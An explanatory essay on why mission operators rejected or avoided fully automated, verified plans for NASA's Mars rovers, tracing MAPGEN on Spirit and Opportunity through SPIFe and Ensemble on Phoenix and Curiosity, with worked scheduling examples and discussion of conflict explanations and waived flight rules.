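# Why operators reject automated plans that are verified but opaque

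## Verified plans, opaque plans and the people who approve them

Automated planning software works out which activities a spacecraft, a person or another program should carry out, and when or in what order. Before anyone acts on the resulting plan, a program can check it against conditions such as safety rules and energy limits. Where mistakes are expensive, people then decide whether to go ahead, and they sometimes reject plans that pass the check. On the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, for instance, operators rarely used the command that generated a complete plan. Part of the reason people reject verified plans is that passing a check establishes little about a plan.

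### What goes in and what comes out

In this section, "planner" means a program, not a person. In *Simple Planner on Mars2020*, Moffi, Chien and colleagues (2024) describe the software that runs on Mars and schedules the Perseverance rover's activities. They define automated planning as using a model of actions, states and resources to produce plans that achieve the operators' intent and respect limits on safety, time of day, energy and data volume.

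The operators add the day's requests to this model. Each request specifies an activity, its expected duration, and its constraints, which are conditions the plan must meet, such as an order, a time window or an energy limit. Operators also set priorities to decide which requests give way, because there are usually more than can fit in the plan. Perseverance's operators, for example, mark some activities as mandatory and others as optional. In *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, their account of the Spirit and Opportunity planner, Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues report that the mission encouraged scientists to request more than the rovers could do, so that no rover time or energy went to waste.

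Bresina and colleagues also sort the constraints by where they come from. Model constraints apply every day and include many of the flight rules, which are standing safety constraints on operating a spacecraft, such as the rule against moving the rover's arm during a drive. Daily constraints express what scientists need from particular observations, for example that several measurements of atmospheric haze be at least 30 minutes apart. The software itself adds expedient constraints during its search, whenever a rule allows more than one arrangement and it must choose one.

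The planner produces a set of activities with times, along with the requests that did not fit. *COCPIT*, by Deliz, Connell and colleagues, describes the ground planning tool for Perseverance and separates planning (choosing the activities and their constraints) from scheduling (fixing exact start times). In practice, people often call software for either job a planner.

### Valid, good and understood

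A verified plan passes every check encoded in the software's model. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004), which describes a widely used checking program, gives the usual definition that a plan is valid if every step can be executed and the final state satisfies the goal. The check is a mechanical procedure. The program starts from the initial state, confirms that the first action's preconditions hold, updates the state with that action's effects, and repeats this for each later action before checking that the goal holds at the end.

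In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) point out that people cannot check long plans by hand. They also found that VAL had bugs and accepted some faulty plans, so they built a checker with a machine-checked proof that the program implements the definition of validity. The proof shows that the code matches the definition, but not that the model matches conditions on Mars. If the model allows 90 minutes for a drive and soft sand stretches it to 120, the plan fails even though the proof is still correct.

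A valid plan can also be a bad one. Howey and colleagues note that some goals cannot be expressed in any planning language because they are "technical, political, ambiguous, prioritized, secretive or changeable". Trying to complete the model before generating any plans may not solve this. Eifler, in a thesis on explanation in planning, observes that users often have trouble identifying their objectives in advance and that these objectives often conflict, so it suits users better to look at sample plans and refine their preferences from there. Operators may discover an unencoded preference, one the model does not represent, only when a plan violates it.

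Whether anyone understands the plan is a separate question, and the answer depends on the reader and the time available as much as on the plan. A plan is opaque if its reviewer cannot follow its structure or reasons in the time available, and legible if the reviewer can follow and restate it. The same timetable can be legible to the person who spent the afternoon building it and opaque to a colleague who sees it for ten minutes. A legible plan can also be bad, but the reviewer can notice this because they can follow the plan.

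### A rover's day with three activities

Suppose that a rover works from 10:00 to 15:00 and has three requests: imaging (30 minutes), an arm activity (60 minutes) and a drive (90 minutes). For the sake of the light, imaging must start between 11:00 and 12:00. The drive must begin at least 30 minutes after imaging ends. The arm activity and the drive must not overlap, though the camera and the arm may work at the same time. Two plans that pass every check are:

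| | Arm activity | Imaging | Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10:00–11:00 | 11:00–11:30 | 12:00–13:30 |
| Plan B | 13:30–14:30 | 11:00–11:30 | 12:00–13:30 |

The operators also prefer the rover to finish early, so that its solar panels can recharge the battery before night, but nobody encoded this preference. The model requires a minimum charge, which both plans meet, but doesn't treat more charge as better. Bresina and colleagues describe a similar gap, in which the energy limit may come from a minimum battery level while the operators would prefer to end the day above some higher level. Plan A is better, but if a program returned Plan B, its own checks would not detect an error.

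The standard method for checking whether any timetable exists comes from *Temporal constraint networks* (Dechter, Meiri and Pearl, 1991). It treats the start and end of each activity as points in time and writes every constraint as a limit on the difference between two points, in the form X<sub>j</sub> − X<sub>i</sub> ≤ c. In a diagram of these constraints, each point is a dot and each limit is an arrow labelled with its number of minutes. Adding up the limits around a closed loop of arrows gives a limit on the difference between a point and itself, which must be zero. If the sum is negative, the constraints require some moment to come before itself, so no timetable can satisfy them. Dechter and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, also prove that a timetable exists whenever no loop has a negative sum.

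A shortest-path calculation, the kind route-finding software uses, performs the test quickly even on large networks and gives the earliest and latest possible time for every point. In the example, the drive can start at any time from 12:00 to 13:30 if the arm activity comes first, but it must start by 12:30 if the drive comes first, to leave time for the arm activity.

The ban on overlap does not fit this scheme directly because it allows either order, arm before drive or drive before arm. Bresina and Morris (2006) explain in *Explanations and Recommendations for Temporal Inconsistencies* that the planner picks one order by rule of thumb and adds this "expedient constraint" to the network as an ordinary constraint. If the search gets stuck, the planner may go back and try the other order.

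Next, the operators require the drive to end by 13:00, so that an orbiter passing overhead then can relay the drive's pictures. Imaging cannot start before 11:00, so with thirty minutes of imaging, a thirty-minute gap and a ninety-minute drive, the earliest finish is 13:30, half an hour too late. The earliest imaging time, the two durations, the gap and the new deadline form a conflict set, a smallest group of constraints that cannot all be met together. Planning papers often call this a minimal nogood. Relaxing any one of the five by half an hour makes a plan possible again. Moving the arm activity would not help, because it is not part of the conflict.

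Conflicts are harder to understand when they involve an expedient constraint. If the arm activity in Plan B, without the orbiter, must end by 14:00, the software finds a conflict, because imaging, gap, drive and arm activity in sequence take until 14:30. The requests are compatible, as Plan A shows. The conflict comes from the order "drive before arm", which no operator chose. Bresina and Morris report that the screen used for Spirit and Opportunity did not show these orderings, and that conflict sets could run to hundreds of constraints, partly because each activity expanded into many low-level steps. One conflict they analyzed had forty-nine links in the mission's own model. Simplifying the model and merging some steps reduced it to nine, and moving one spectrometer reading to the other side of a communications session resolved it.

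### How a plan gets approved

A rover team can typically send commands at most once per sol, a Martian day of about 24 hours and 40 minutes (Verma, Hartman and colleagues, 2022, *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations*). Nobody can step in halfway through a drive, so the team does much of its careful work in the hours before it sends the commands.

*Best Practices in Shift Handover Communication* (Parke and Mishkin, 2005) describes the planning work in the first months of Spirit's mission, when it took about 18 hours and three shifts. Scientists and engineers assessed the data from the previous sol. About 66 people then met for two hours to argue over competing proposals. The operators built a detailed activity plan and took it to an approval meeting. Specialists then turned the plan into command sequences, and people at a final meeting decided whether to transmit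 them. The last two meetings are approval gates, points at which named people must accept a plan before the rover carries it out.

At the earlier gate, one operator, the Tactical Activity Planner, presented the plan to scientists and mission specialists, who criticised it. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* says these operators had to "understand, defend, and sign-off on the validity of the plan". *My first day roving on Mars*, a new recruit's account of the job on Opportunity's team, describes some of the negotiation behind this approval. The recruit had to work with experts on payload, heat, mobility and more to decide which pictures to take and when, where to drive, and whether there was enough power.

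Rover teams divide responsibility for a plan among several people. In NASA JPL's *Science Operations* for the Curiosity rover, a chair is responsible for bringing the scientists to consensus and decides when they cannot agree. Science and engineering both approve the activity plan. A lead for each instrument validates that instrument's commands, and in the later, single-shift routine the chair verifies that every lead has done so. A documentarian records why the team chose one observation over another. Perseverance has a similar role, which NASA says is meant to let the next day's team know what happened and why. Perseverance's planning tool also lets a senior user lock the plan once the changes are final, so that nobody accidentally alters what the team has reviewed.

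Recording reasons has a practical basis. Parke and Mishkin reviewed research on shift changes in nursing and industry and conclude that handovers work better when they convey problems, hypotheses and intent than when they list events, as generated plans usually do.

Plans that people make need explaining too. In *Soft Skills for Hard Missions*, Chan, Kim and colleagues (2026) observed Perseverance's operators over five sols and sorted 585 behaviours into 19 types. These included stating the motive behind a decision, stressing the constraints on an activity, and explaining how a particular machine or algorithm works, a type they called "Black Box Opener". The study did not test whether these behaviours improved the plans. It does show that asking for reasons is ordinary among such operators, so a request to explain a generated plan is weak evidence of hostility to machines.

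### Rejecting, editing and never asking

Operators can turn a plan down in several ways, and each leaves different evidence. Somebody who rejects a plan at an approval gate has looked at it and will usually have to give a reason, which may be recorded in the minutes. Editing leaves two versions to compare, the generated plan and the one sent to the spacecraft. The size of the edit matters because a team that moves one activity by ten minutes has mostly accepted the software's work.

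An operator who never generates a plan leaves almost no evidence of why. A count of rejected plans would be zero, just as if operators had accepted every plan. Usage logs can distinguish the two cases. Interviews can too, and they can also reveal the operators' reasons, though only as explained in hindsight.

### Four candidate explanations

Bresina and colleagues' account of the Spirit and Opportunity planner suggests three reasons an operator might refuse a verified plan, and Howey and colleagues suggest a fourth. These reasons lead to different predictions.

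Operators may reject a plan because they can't follow it. If so, they should accept the same plan more often when it comes with an explanation, in smaller pieces or with another hour to read it, and they should accept plans less often as the plans grow longer. Asking an operator to restate why the arm activity comes before the drive would also test this directly.

The operator may instead understand the plan and see something that the model omits, like the battery in Plan B. Signs of this include a specific complaint or a series of edits that consistently change plans in the same direction. Adding the missing preference to the model should end the refusals, but explaining the plan should not, and might cause more of them by making the defect easier to spot.

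An operator who understands a plan and finds no fault in it may still be reluctant to use it if they have to defend it to others. Scientists will ask why their observation was dropped, and "the program left it out" is a poor answer. If this is the obstacle, the same operator should be willing to use a generated plan in a rehearsal or as private advice, but avoid it when they have to sign for it. Changing who signs should change whether the operator uses the same plan.

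Finally, if operators reject plans because they distrust machines, the plan's origin should matter. Researchers could test this by giving two groups an identical plan, telling one that a colleague wrote it and the other that a program did, and comparing their verdicts. A difference would be hard to explain by opacity or a missing preference. The need to defend the plan could still contribute, if colleagues forgive a person's mistake more readily than a program's. Howey and colleagues mention resistance in some applications to replacing human operators entirely. They recommend building trust through mixed-initiative planning, in which a person and a program take turns building and changing one plan. They offer this as an observation, without data. If they are right, a good track record should reduce the resistance.

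Some of the most readily available evidence does not distinguish well between these explanations. Operators who like to build a plan step by step with the software's help may do so to keep track of it, to include preferences that the model lacks, or to prepare their arguments for the meeting. Growing acceptance over the years is also ambiguous, because the model, the operators' skill and their trust in the software tend to improve together.

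## Spirit and Opportunity: the full automatic plan that was rarely used

MAPGEN (Mixed-initiative Activity Plan Generator) was the planning software for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in January 2004. Two NASA centres, Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), developed it over three years at a cost of $3.25 million, according to a NASA release that SpaceNews carried in April 2004. MAPGEN could turn a day's requests into a complete plan with a single command. Operators used the software every day but seldom used that command, and MAPGEN's developers published an account of why.

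### The time available

The mission aimed to send both rovers new commands every sol. Each rover transmitted its data late in the Martian afternoon and needed its next commands in the morning, so the team on Earth worked while the rover slept overnight. Bresina and colleagues put the time available for ground operations at 19.5 hours per cycle, and the planning process described earlier took roughly 18 of those hours.

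Building the activity plan took only part of that time, initially up to four hours for one sol (Barrett, Bass and colleagues, 2009, *A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations*). In those hours the Tactical Activity Planner had to cut the scientists' requests down to what the rover could do, arrange what remained, and prepare to defend the cuts and the arrangement at the approval meeting. A major change at the meeting would have reduced the time left for writing and checking the rover's commands.

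Spacecraft teams had traditionally planned by hand and used software mainly to simulate a plan and flag violations of flight rules. MAPGEN's developers wanted software to do more of the work, but they rejected the usual approach in automated planning, where the operator loads the goals, pushes a button and waits, as unacceptable for this mission. In early tests, users had found a fully automatic plan too hard to analyse in the time available. The developers also thought it infeasible to encode everything that made one plan better than another. Both problems recurred once the rovers were on Mars.

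### An editor joined to a constraint engine

The mission required the developers to build on APGEN, a plan editor that JPL had already used for several spacecraft. APGEN stored each activity at a specific time, simulated the day to calculate resource use, and reported any problems. It had no record of how activities depended on one another, so it could not help fix those problems. The developers added EUROPA, a constraint engine from Ames, to provide that help. EUROPA stored each start and end time as a variable with a range of possible values, and linked the variables in the kind of network described earlier. The two programs kept separate databases, and another component copied changes between them.

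APGEN's screen had no convenient way to enter the daily constraints, so the developers wrote a separate Constraint Editor. An operator could use it to specify, for example, that a drive to a particular rock must end by 13:30. Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues, in *MAPGEN*, illustrate the combined system with a picture that the rover must take between 10:10 and 10:30. An editor without active enforcement lets the operator put the picture at any time and gives a warning if the time is wrong, whereas MAPGEN stops the picture at either end of the interval as the operator drags it.

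Operators still viewed the plan in APGEN, which had never had constraints between activities to display. This may be why the orderings that the planner imposed stayed invisible, which later made the planner's failures hard to understand.

### Three commands

Requests not yet in the plan appeared in a part of the screen called the hopper. Operators could move them into the plan with three commands, which differed in how much they left to the planner.

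"Plan all" gave the planner every request. For each one, the planner added any supporting activities and looked for a place in the plan that satisfied all the constraints. The developers wanted quick responses, so they limited the search effort for each activity according to its priority, and the planner rejected any activity that exceeded its limit. It could leave out an observation that a longer search would have fitted in.

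"Plan selected goals" did the same for only the requests the operator picked, adding them to the existing plan. Operators could repeat it, a few requests at a time, until the plan was full. With "Place selected goals", the operator indicated roughly when a single activity should happen, and the planner searched for a valid plan with the activity as close to that time as possible.

The earlier example, with imaging, an arm activity and a drive between 10:00 and 15:00, shows how the commands differ. The full command might return Plan B, with the arm activity after the drive, and the operator would have to work out whether anything required that order. With the second command, the operator could add imaging and the drive, check them, and then add the arm activity. If the software placed it after the drive, the operator would have only that placement to consider. With the third, the operator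 could ask for the arm activity at 10:00 and get Plan A, which finishes an hour earlier, though the software would still have no information that finishing early was desirable.

### Changing a plan without disrupting it

MAPGEN's plans were flexible. The software kept a range of possible times for each activity and displayed one of them. When an operator dragged an activity within its range, which was called a "constrained move", the software shifted other activities as needed to keep the plan valid. If the operator moved imaging in Plan A from 11:00 to 11:30, the drive would move to 12:30 to preserve the 30-minute gap.

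Constrained moves respected the orderings the planner had chosen as well as the constraints people had set. If an operator tried to drag Plan B's arm activity into the morning, it would stop at 13:30, because the planner had put the drive first and the drive cannot end before then. The developers provided a "super-move" for such cases. In another version of their paper, Bresina and colleagues describe this as a small replanning operation. The software removes the activity from the plan, and when the operator drops it at a new time, the planner searches for a valid plan with the activity as close as possible to that time. If the search fails, the plan stays as it was.

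When the software had to choose times, it tried to change the existing plan as little as possible. It kept a reference schedule, normally the plan as the operator last saw it, and dealt with the start and end of each activity in turn. In the procedure that Bresina and Morris set out, a point with reference time t and an allowed range from l to u gets the new time

x = min(max(t, l), u)

Each point keeps its old time if the constraints still allow it and otherwise moves to the nearest allowed time. After setting a point, the software updates the ranges of the remaining points and goes on to the next. If scientists decide that imaging in Plan A must start no earlier than 11:20, imaging moves to 11:20 and the drive to 12:20, while the arm activity stays at 10:00.

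The planner also used the reference schedule as a guide when ordering two activities, so operators could sketch a rough plan in the hopper and ask the planner to complete it. The developers hoped that small changes would feel natural, and an operator who understood the plan before a change would probably still understand most of it afterwards. The full command offered less of this benefit because an operator who started with an empty plan had little familiar to preserve.

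### Why operators avoided the full command

Bresina and colleagues describe the full command's plans as near-optimal in the number of observations they contained, but give no figures. The developers say operators rarely used the command for two reasons. Its plans tended to lack an intuitive structure, which made them difficult for the operator to explain at the approval meeting, and they often fell short on preferences that neither the model nor the priorities captured.

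The paper contains no example of an unintuitive plan. The spreadsheets that operators later used divided the rover's day into blocks with names such as "AM Science" and "Remote Sensing", which suggests they expected plans to have a similar structure. A search designed to fit in as many observations as possible won't necessarily keep such blocks together.

The developers give specific examples of preferences that were not encoded. Scientists could require three atmospheric images to be at least 30 minutes and at most six hours apart, but could not ask for the widest possible spacing. They could restrict a spectrometer reading to between 10:00 and 15:00, but could not specify that close to noon was best. The model also did not include which cuts scientists would mind least, what pattern of resource use operators found acceptable, or how hard a plan would be to turn into commands. The developers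 worked on some of these problems. *Mission Operations Planning with Preferences* (Bresina, Khatib and McGann, 2006) looked for ways to optimise preferences without keeping the operator waiting too long.

Opacity and missing preferences are hard to separate here. A plan with a simple structure is easier to explain and probably also easier to turn into commands. An operator who dislikes a complicated plan may be worried about explaining it at the meeting, about the extra work for colleagues, or both.

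The popularity of "plan selected goals" could be explained by the full plan's opacity or by preferences missing from the model. Bresina and colleagues say that repeated use of it led to a result similar to the full command's. If operators would accept much the same plan in pieces, its contents can't have been the main problem, which fits the prediction that operators who can't follow a plan will accept it more readily in smaller portions. But operators adjusted the plan between steps, so the remaining differences may have reflected the preferences that the model lacked. The developers mention both understanding and fine-tuning as benefits, along with the practical benefit of having a complete plan ready at almost any time.

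Having to answer for the plan clearly mattered as well, since the developers describe the problem with its structure in terms of what the operator could explain at the meeting. I doubt</br>

 that this was the whole reason, because an operator who worried only about the meeting could have run the full command privately to see what would fit and then built a plan to present. Frequent private use would be hard to square with the developers' statement that operators rarely used the command. General distrust of machines fits the evidence worst. The same operators routinely let the same planner insert observations, choose orderings and shift activities.

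All of this comes from the developers' own account. The basic fact is credible because they had little to gain from reporting that operators rarely used their most automated command. The reasons they give for it deserve more caution, because those reasons call for better explanations and work on preferences, and the rest of the paper presents their own research on both.

The paper also gives no usage counts. "Rarely" could mean once a week or twice in the whole mission, and some operators may have used the command more than others. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina and Morris, 2007) reports that staff were still using MAPGEN daily after more than two years, but that covers the whole tool, not the full command specifically. A log of each use of the full command would help, especially if it recorded what the operator did next. Repeated edits in the same direction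 would suggest a missing preference, while discarding the plan and rebuilding it in pieces would point more toward opacity.

Mission staff estimated that MAPGEN increased the rovers' scientific output by 20 to 40 percent, according to the release in SpaceNews. The release does not explain how they made the estimate, which again covers the whole tool. If operators mostly built their plans in pieces, most of any gain came without the full automatic planning command.

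### Conflict sets hundreds of constraints long

The developers' clearest lesson from the mission was that the planner needed to give better explanations, especially when it could not do what the operator asked. MAPGEN had an explanation feature that displayed a conflict set when constraints clashed. Operators found it useful in the Constraint Editor, where they dealt with whole activities and with constraints that scientists had set. For building plans, only the developers used it, to debug, because the conflict sets were too long for an operator to read under time pressure.

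Conflict sets were long partly because operators built plans in pieces. This made the plans easier to follow, but when an operator added an activity, the software began to enforce its constraints, which often clashed with orderings the planner had already chosen. The resulting failures were hard to follow. The rest of the length came from the low-level steps inside each activity, all of which appeared in the conflict set if the activity's duration contributed to the conflict.

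The 49-link conflict described earlier, from Bresina and Morris, arose when an operator tried to add a reading with the X-ray spectrometer on the rover's arm. This had to come before a second X-ray reading, which in turn had to come before a reading with another instrument, the Mössbauer spectrometer. The planner had already decided that the rover would switch on the Mössbauer spectrometer before a communications session with an orbiter, because the two could not overlap. To the nearest minute, the times add up as follows:

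| Part of the chain | Time |
|---|---|
| First X-ray reading | 8 h 39 min |
| Second X-ray reading | 8 h 11 min |
| Moving the arm and switching on the Mössbauer spectrometer | 4 min |
| Gap before the communications session | 7 min |
| **Total needed** | **17 h 1 min** |
| **Available before the session** | **12 h 28 min** |

This conflict set lost 40 links, 19 when the developers simplified the model and 21 when the software merged the steps inside each activity. The first X-ray reading, for example, involves moving the arm, switching the instrument on, collecting data for eight hours and switching it off. The software replaces the nine links for these steps with one link of 8 hours and 39 minutes.

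Bresina and colleagues describe a second stage of compression, which merges runs of durations and daily constraints because the operator should already know them. The planner's own orderings, which the operator may not know, stay separate. On examples from the mission, the two stages together typically shortened conflict sets by a factor of ten. A set of 300 constraints would shrink to 30, which is still a lot to read before a meeting. Merging can also make the summary confusing, so the developers suggested letting operators expand any part of it.

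Bresina and Morris also turned the shortened conflict set into sentences. Here, the message said that the second X-ray reading had to start at least 8 hours and 39 minutes into the plan, but could currently start no later than 4 hours and 7 minutes in. The software gave both times in seconds. According to the message, the latest start time was due partly to the planner's decision to put the Mössbauer spectrometer before the communications session, a decision the operator could not have seen on the screen.

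The software then recommended removing the Mössbauer reading, adding the new X-ray reading, and putting the Mössbauer reading back. This moved the Mössbauer reading to after the communications session, so the operator could keep every observation. Someone who saw only that the new reading did not fit might well have dropped it.

The method covers only conflicts that appear as soon as the software applies the new activity's constraints. An activity can also fail because each available gap is too small for a different reason, and then there is no single conflict to display. The software did not test its recommendations before showing them, so some could fail.

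Bresina and Morris built all this into a separate copy of MAPGEN and had not yet tested it with operators, who were few and busy. The tenfold reduction in the explanations' length therefore does not show that operators would have understood the shorter versions.

At the approval meeting, the operator has to justify a plan in which everything fits, so an explanation of why an activity does not fit would not be enough either. The developers listed other questions that the software should answer, such as what would have to be removed to make room for a longer drive, or which parts of a panorama could still fit. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) describes Crosscheck, a later tool for Perseverance's ground team that focuses on why the scheduler did what it did.

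### Skeleton plans in a spreadsheet

Five years after the landings, the team had stopped living on Martian time and worked weekday shifts, so a single shift sometimes had to plan three sols. Barrett and colleagues describe a step the team had added before MAPGEN to save effort. Operators first made a skeleton plan, an Excel spreadsheet that divided the sol into broad blocks around the communications sessions and predicted how much energy the rover would gain or lose. They adjusted the block lengths until the energy prediction was acceptable. Scientists then chose observations to fit the blocks, and could ask for a new or different block if there was enough power.

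Activity planning for a single sol once took up to four hours. By 2009, a skeleton plan for one sol often took less than 15 minutes, and the activity planning that followed often took less than 45 minutes for up to three sols. At those rates, planning three sols would take about an hour and a half. Comparing the old and new figures overstates the improvement, because the old figure is an upper limit and the new ones describe common cases. The team had also gained years of experience, and the new schedule let a rover drive and move its arm only once per shift, which probably made the plans simpler.

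By the time the activities reached MAPGEN, people had made most of the important decisions. The science activities usually just had to run one after another within their blocks, and a nearly automatic procedure added the constraints for this. Operators still deleted or shortened observations to save resources and moved others earlier to fill gaps, but the skeleton plan was usually precise enough that they had little to do in MAPGEN but inspect the plan.

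Skeleton plans gave operators a structure they understood before they opened the planner, which supports the view that opacity had been a problem. But they also let operators settle energy and timing by hand, and so apply some preferences that the planner didn't encode. Barrett and colleagues themselves emphasise simplicity. At the start of the day, an operator cared only about when the rover would be awake and how much power it would use, and the full planner took more work than was needed to settle that.

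The team's staffing suggests another motive for avoiding automation, which the four explanations don't quite cover. Assigning people to shifts is a standard scheduling problem that existing tools can solve, but the team did it by hand in a spreadsheet every two months because this gave them a feel for which positions needed more trainees. People may understand a generated plan, agree with it and trust its source, and still lose what they would have learned by making it themselves.

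Under the new routine, the constraints between science activities made small changes easy but large ones difficult, such as moving an observation from one sol to another. People rarely asked for large changes because of this difficulty and the lack of time.

Approval still involved a lot of human inspection. After agreeing on the day's activities, the team met to approve the schedule, along with the software's validity reports and the planned drive and arm movements. It met again to approve the command sequences, then inspected the final, integrated version before transmitting it.

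The team could also approve a plan that failed a check by formally waiving a flight rule. Barrett and colleagues explain that it sometimes did so, for example when analysis showed that the rule did not apply, or when breaking it would reduce the danger to a spacecraft already in trouble. MAPGEN was poorly suited to this because it kept the underlying plan consistent at all times. Its developers had designed a way to switch rules off and on again but never had the chance to implement it. Later tools for the Phoenix lander, the Curiosity rover and astronaut crews gave the planner more of an advisory role.

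## Phoenix, Curiosity and astronaut crews: the planner as adviser

During the first ninety days of the Spirit and Opportunity missions, human-computer interaction specialists from NASA Ames watched how the operations teams planned. *The design of efficient ground software tools* (McCurdy, Pyrzak and Vera, 2006) concluded that MAPGEN's technology was solid but that neglect of how people would use it had held it back. Ames and JPL drew on these observations when they built planning tools for the Phoenix lander, which reached Mars in May 2008, and the Curiosity rover, which landed in 2012. In the new tools, the planner mostly gave advice, and the user decided whether to take it.

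### A planner that waits for a request

*Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble*, by Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues, described the design before Phoenix flew. Ensemble is a platform that combines programs from different teams into one application. On Spirit and Opportunity, operators had passed each plan from tool to tool through mostly one-way translations, so a late change that needed an earlier tool was hard to make. In Ensemble, every program works on the same copy of the plan. Its SPIFe (Scheduling and Planning Interface for Exploration) components provide the timeline on which people arrange activities. A newer version of EUROPA, MAPGEN's constraint engine, checks the timing.

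The user can put an activity almost anywhere on the timeline. EUROPA checks for timing violations in the background, and SPIFe lists them and tries to explain the cause of each. The plan stays as it is until the user selects "Fix Violations". EUROPA then calculates new times and may remove an activity if none work. SPIFe marks each moved activity, displays the change, and lets the user undo it. The software may suggest a new activity or constraint but does not add one itself.

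In the earlier example of a rover's day, imaging ends at 11:30 and the drive must start at least 30 minutes later. If an operator had dragged the drive towards 11:40 in MAPGEN, it would have stopped at 12:00. In SPIFe, the drive would stay at 11:40 with a warning. "Fix Violations" would move it to 12:00 or later, and the operator could then move it back to 11:40.

SPIFe also lets users supply the structure that MAPGEN's operators had found lacking in complete generated plans. Aghevli, Bencomo and McCurdy note in *Scheduling and Planning Interface for Exploration (SPIFe)* that a Mars rover's plan may contain hundreds of activities. Users can group these by scientific purpose or required hardware, then move the groups around or present them to colleagues.

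### Why the user got the last word

One reason for the change came from watching people edit plans. Activities sometimes jumped to new times while a user was working on something else in the plan. Aghevli and colleagues report that this was "very disconcerting" when the user could see no reason for it, even if the jump corrected a real violation. MAPGEN's rule of changing as little as possible had not solved the problem, because even a small change can be hard to understand. Bresina and colleagues had heard a related request from MAPGEN's users, who wanted to limit what the software could alter, for example by protecting a stretch of the day or a set of activities.

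The designers also had to allow for waived rules. When scientists and engineers agreed to relax a rule while negotiating a plan, the software had no record of this, so it would keep "correcting" the plan they had just settled on.

The third problem was that the planner's model could contain bugs. For Spirit and Opportunity, mission staff kept a dictionary of the activities a rover could perform, while a planning expert wrote the model separately, by hand. Aghevli and colleagues say the two often disagreed. For Curiosity, they arranged to generate the model from the mission's dictionary. This removes one source of disagreement, but the model can still be wrong if the dictionary contains a mistake or conditions on Mars have changed since it was written. They point out that there is no time during a day's planning to update the model to match what the operators know.

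These reasons support different accounts of why operators reject plans. An operator startled by a jump can't follow the change, so the problem is opacity and a better explanation might be enough. An operator who knows about a waived rule or a bug understands the change and is right to refuse it. The evidence for both comes from the designers of the replacement, who drew on ninety days of observation. They report no count of how often activities jumped or a bug got in the way, and they did not compare the two designs in an experiment.

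### When the right plan breaks a rule

Suppose that the 30-minute gap between imaging and driving is a flight rule that gives the camera time to cool, and that the drive must end by 13:00 so that an orbiter can relay its pictures. As the earlier example showed, no plan can satisfy both. At the meeting, a camera engineer says that the morning will be so cold that the gap is unnecessary today. The team agrees on this plan:

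| Activity | Time |
|---|---|
| Arm activity | 10:00–11:00 |
| Imaging | 11:00–11:30 |
| Drive | 11:30–13:00 |

The plan does everything the team wants but fails a check. If someone selected "Fix Violations" with the rule still in force, EUROPA could not find new times for all three activities. It would have to drop either imaging or the drive, producing a worse plan that passes every check.

In the SPIFe paper, Aghevli and colleagues write that people judged violations acceptable "in many cases". Some were one-time exceptions, but more often the model or the constraints contained an error or omission. SPIFe lets the user waive a violation and enter a reason, which it stores with the plan for others to look up later.

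So neither passing nor failing a check proves whether a plan is good. This fault differs from the unencoded preferences that troubled MAPGEN's operators, because the model includes a constraint that is false or does not apply, and adding preferences would not fix that.

If most warnings come from errors in the model, people may learn to waive warnings routinely, including valid ones. Requiring a written reason may make them think twice, and may make a bad waiver easier to find afterwards. Aghevli and colleagues do not report how many waivers later proved mistaken.

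### The cost of letting violations stand

Bresina and colleagues explain that MAPGEN kept its plans consistent because many of its most useful features depended on passing information through the plan, and its constraint engine could not do this when the plan contained a violation.

In the plan above, the gap prevents the drive from starting before 12:00, but the deadline requires it to start by 11:30, so it has no permitted start time. The conflict also affects the activities connected to the drive. The constraints form a loop that is 30 minutes short, and each pass around the loop tightens every limit on it by another 30 minutes, so the calculation never reaches final limits. Constrained moves need those limits, so they cannot work.

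To get around this, Bresina and colleagues suggested that the software isolate the inconsistent part of the plan and carry on as usual elsewhere. Ensemble's connection to EUROPA instead let operators switch off individual rules, which MAPGEN had not, and choose whether the software actively enforced flight rules or only reported violations. Switching off the camera rule in the example gives the drive a definite start time, 11:30, and the calculation works again. But if the rule is off for the whole plan, the software will also miss a second breach that nobody agreed to.

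A tool that lists violations instead of preventing them also makes more work, because somebody has to go through the list before the approval meeting. The designers accepted this because it let a team build and repair a plan gradually, passing through invalid versions, and end up with one that it could explain.

### Phoenix and Curiosity in use

Phoenix nearly went without automatic plan repair. According to Aghevli and colleagues, the mission at first left EUROPA out because money and time were tight, another program already checked much of the plan, and people saw a risk in automated planning. That last reason is one of the few signs of general wariness towards planning software in the history of these missions, although "risk" may have meant the risk of delivering new software late. The developers got EUROPA accepted by making it a separate service that the mission could add cheaply and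 later remove. They note the irony that a planner is easier to get approved if it is easy to remove.

EUROPA had a small role on Phoenix. The developers gave it no model of the lander, only the activities' names, their start and end times and the timing constraints between them. It could repair a clash between two observations but had no information about flight rules, which the other program checked. Scientists also kept a list of activities they hoped to propose, for which EUROPA only calculated the earliest time each could start.

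NASA's *Ensemble Planning Tool Used by Phoenix Science Team* describes an episode early in the mission. The robotic arm team asked for an extra observation, and within seconds the person assembling the science plan added it, positioned it, and used the software to check its use of resources. He later used the predicted temperatures to choose a better time, after the instrument had warmed up and its temperature had stabilised. The account does not mention automatic repair.

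The developers intended to go further for Curiosity, with a prototype that could detect and repair breaches of flight rules and work out when the rover should sleep to save power. In Bercher and Höller's *Interview with David E. Smith*, the NASA Ames planning researcher later said that Phoenix and Curiosity had both adopted much of MAPGEN's technology. Marquez, Ludowise and colleagues instead emphasize in *Evolving from Planning and Scheduling to Real-Time Operations Support* that SPIFe "is not a highly automated planning system", because it does not give the user a generated schedule.

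None of these accounts gives a figure for how often operators on either mission selected "Fix Violations" or kept the result. The adoption of SPIFe therefore shows that missions would accept a planner as an adviser, but not whether operators took its advice. Operators had to request each repair and could undo it, so a log of the two commands would have given an unusually direct measure of acceptance. It would have distinguished operators who often requested repairs and then undid them from operators who never used the command.

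### Astronauts who plan their own day

Marquez, Ludowise and colleagues also describe versions of SPIFe for scheduling people, including crews on the International Space Station. Flight controllers on the ground write the crew's schedule, and astronauts who fall behind or get ahead talk to them about what to move. On a voyage to Mars, messages would take many minutes each way, so NASA has been studying whether crews could do some of this scheduling themselves.

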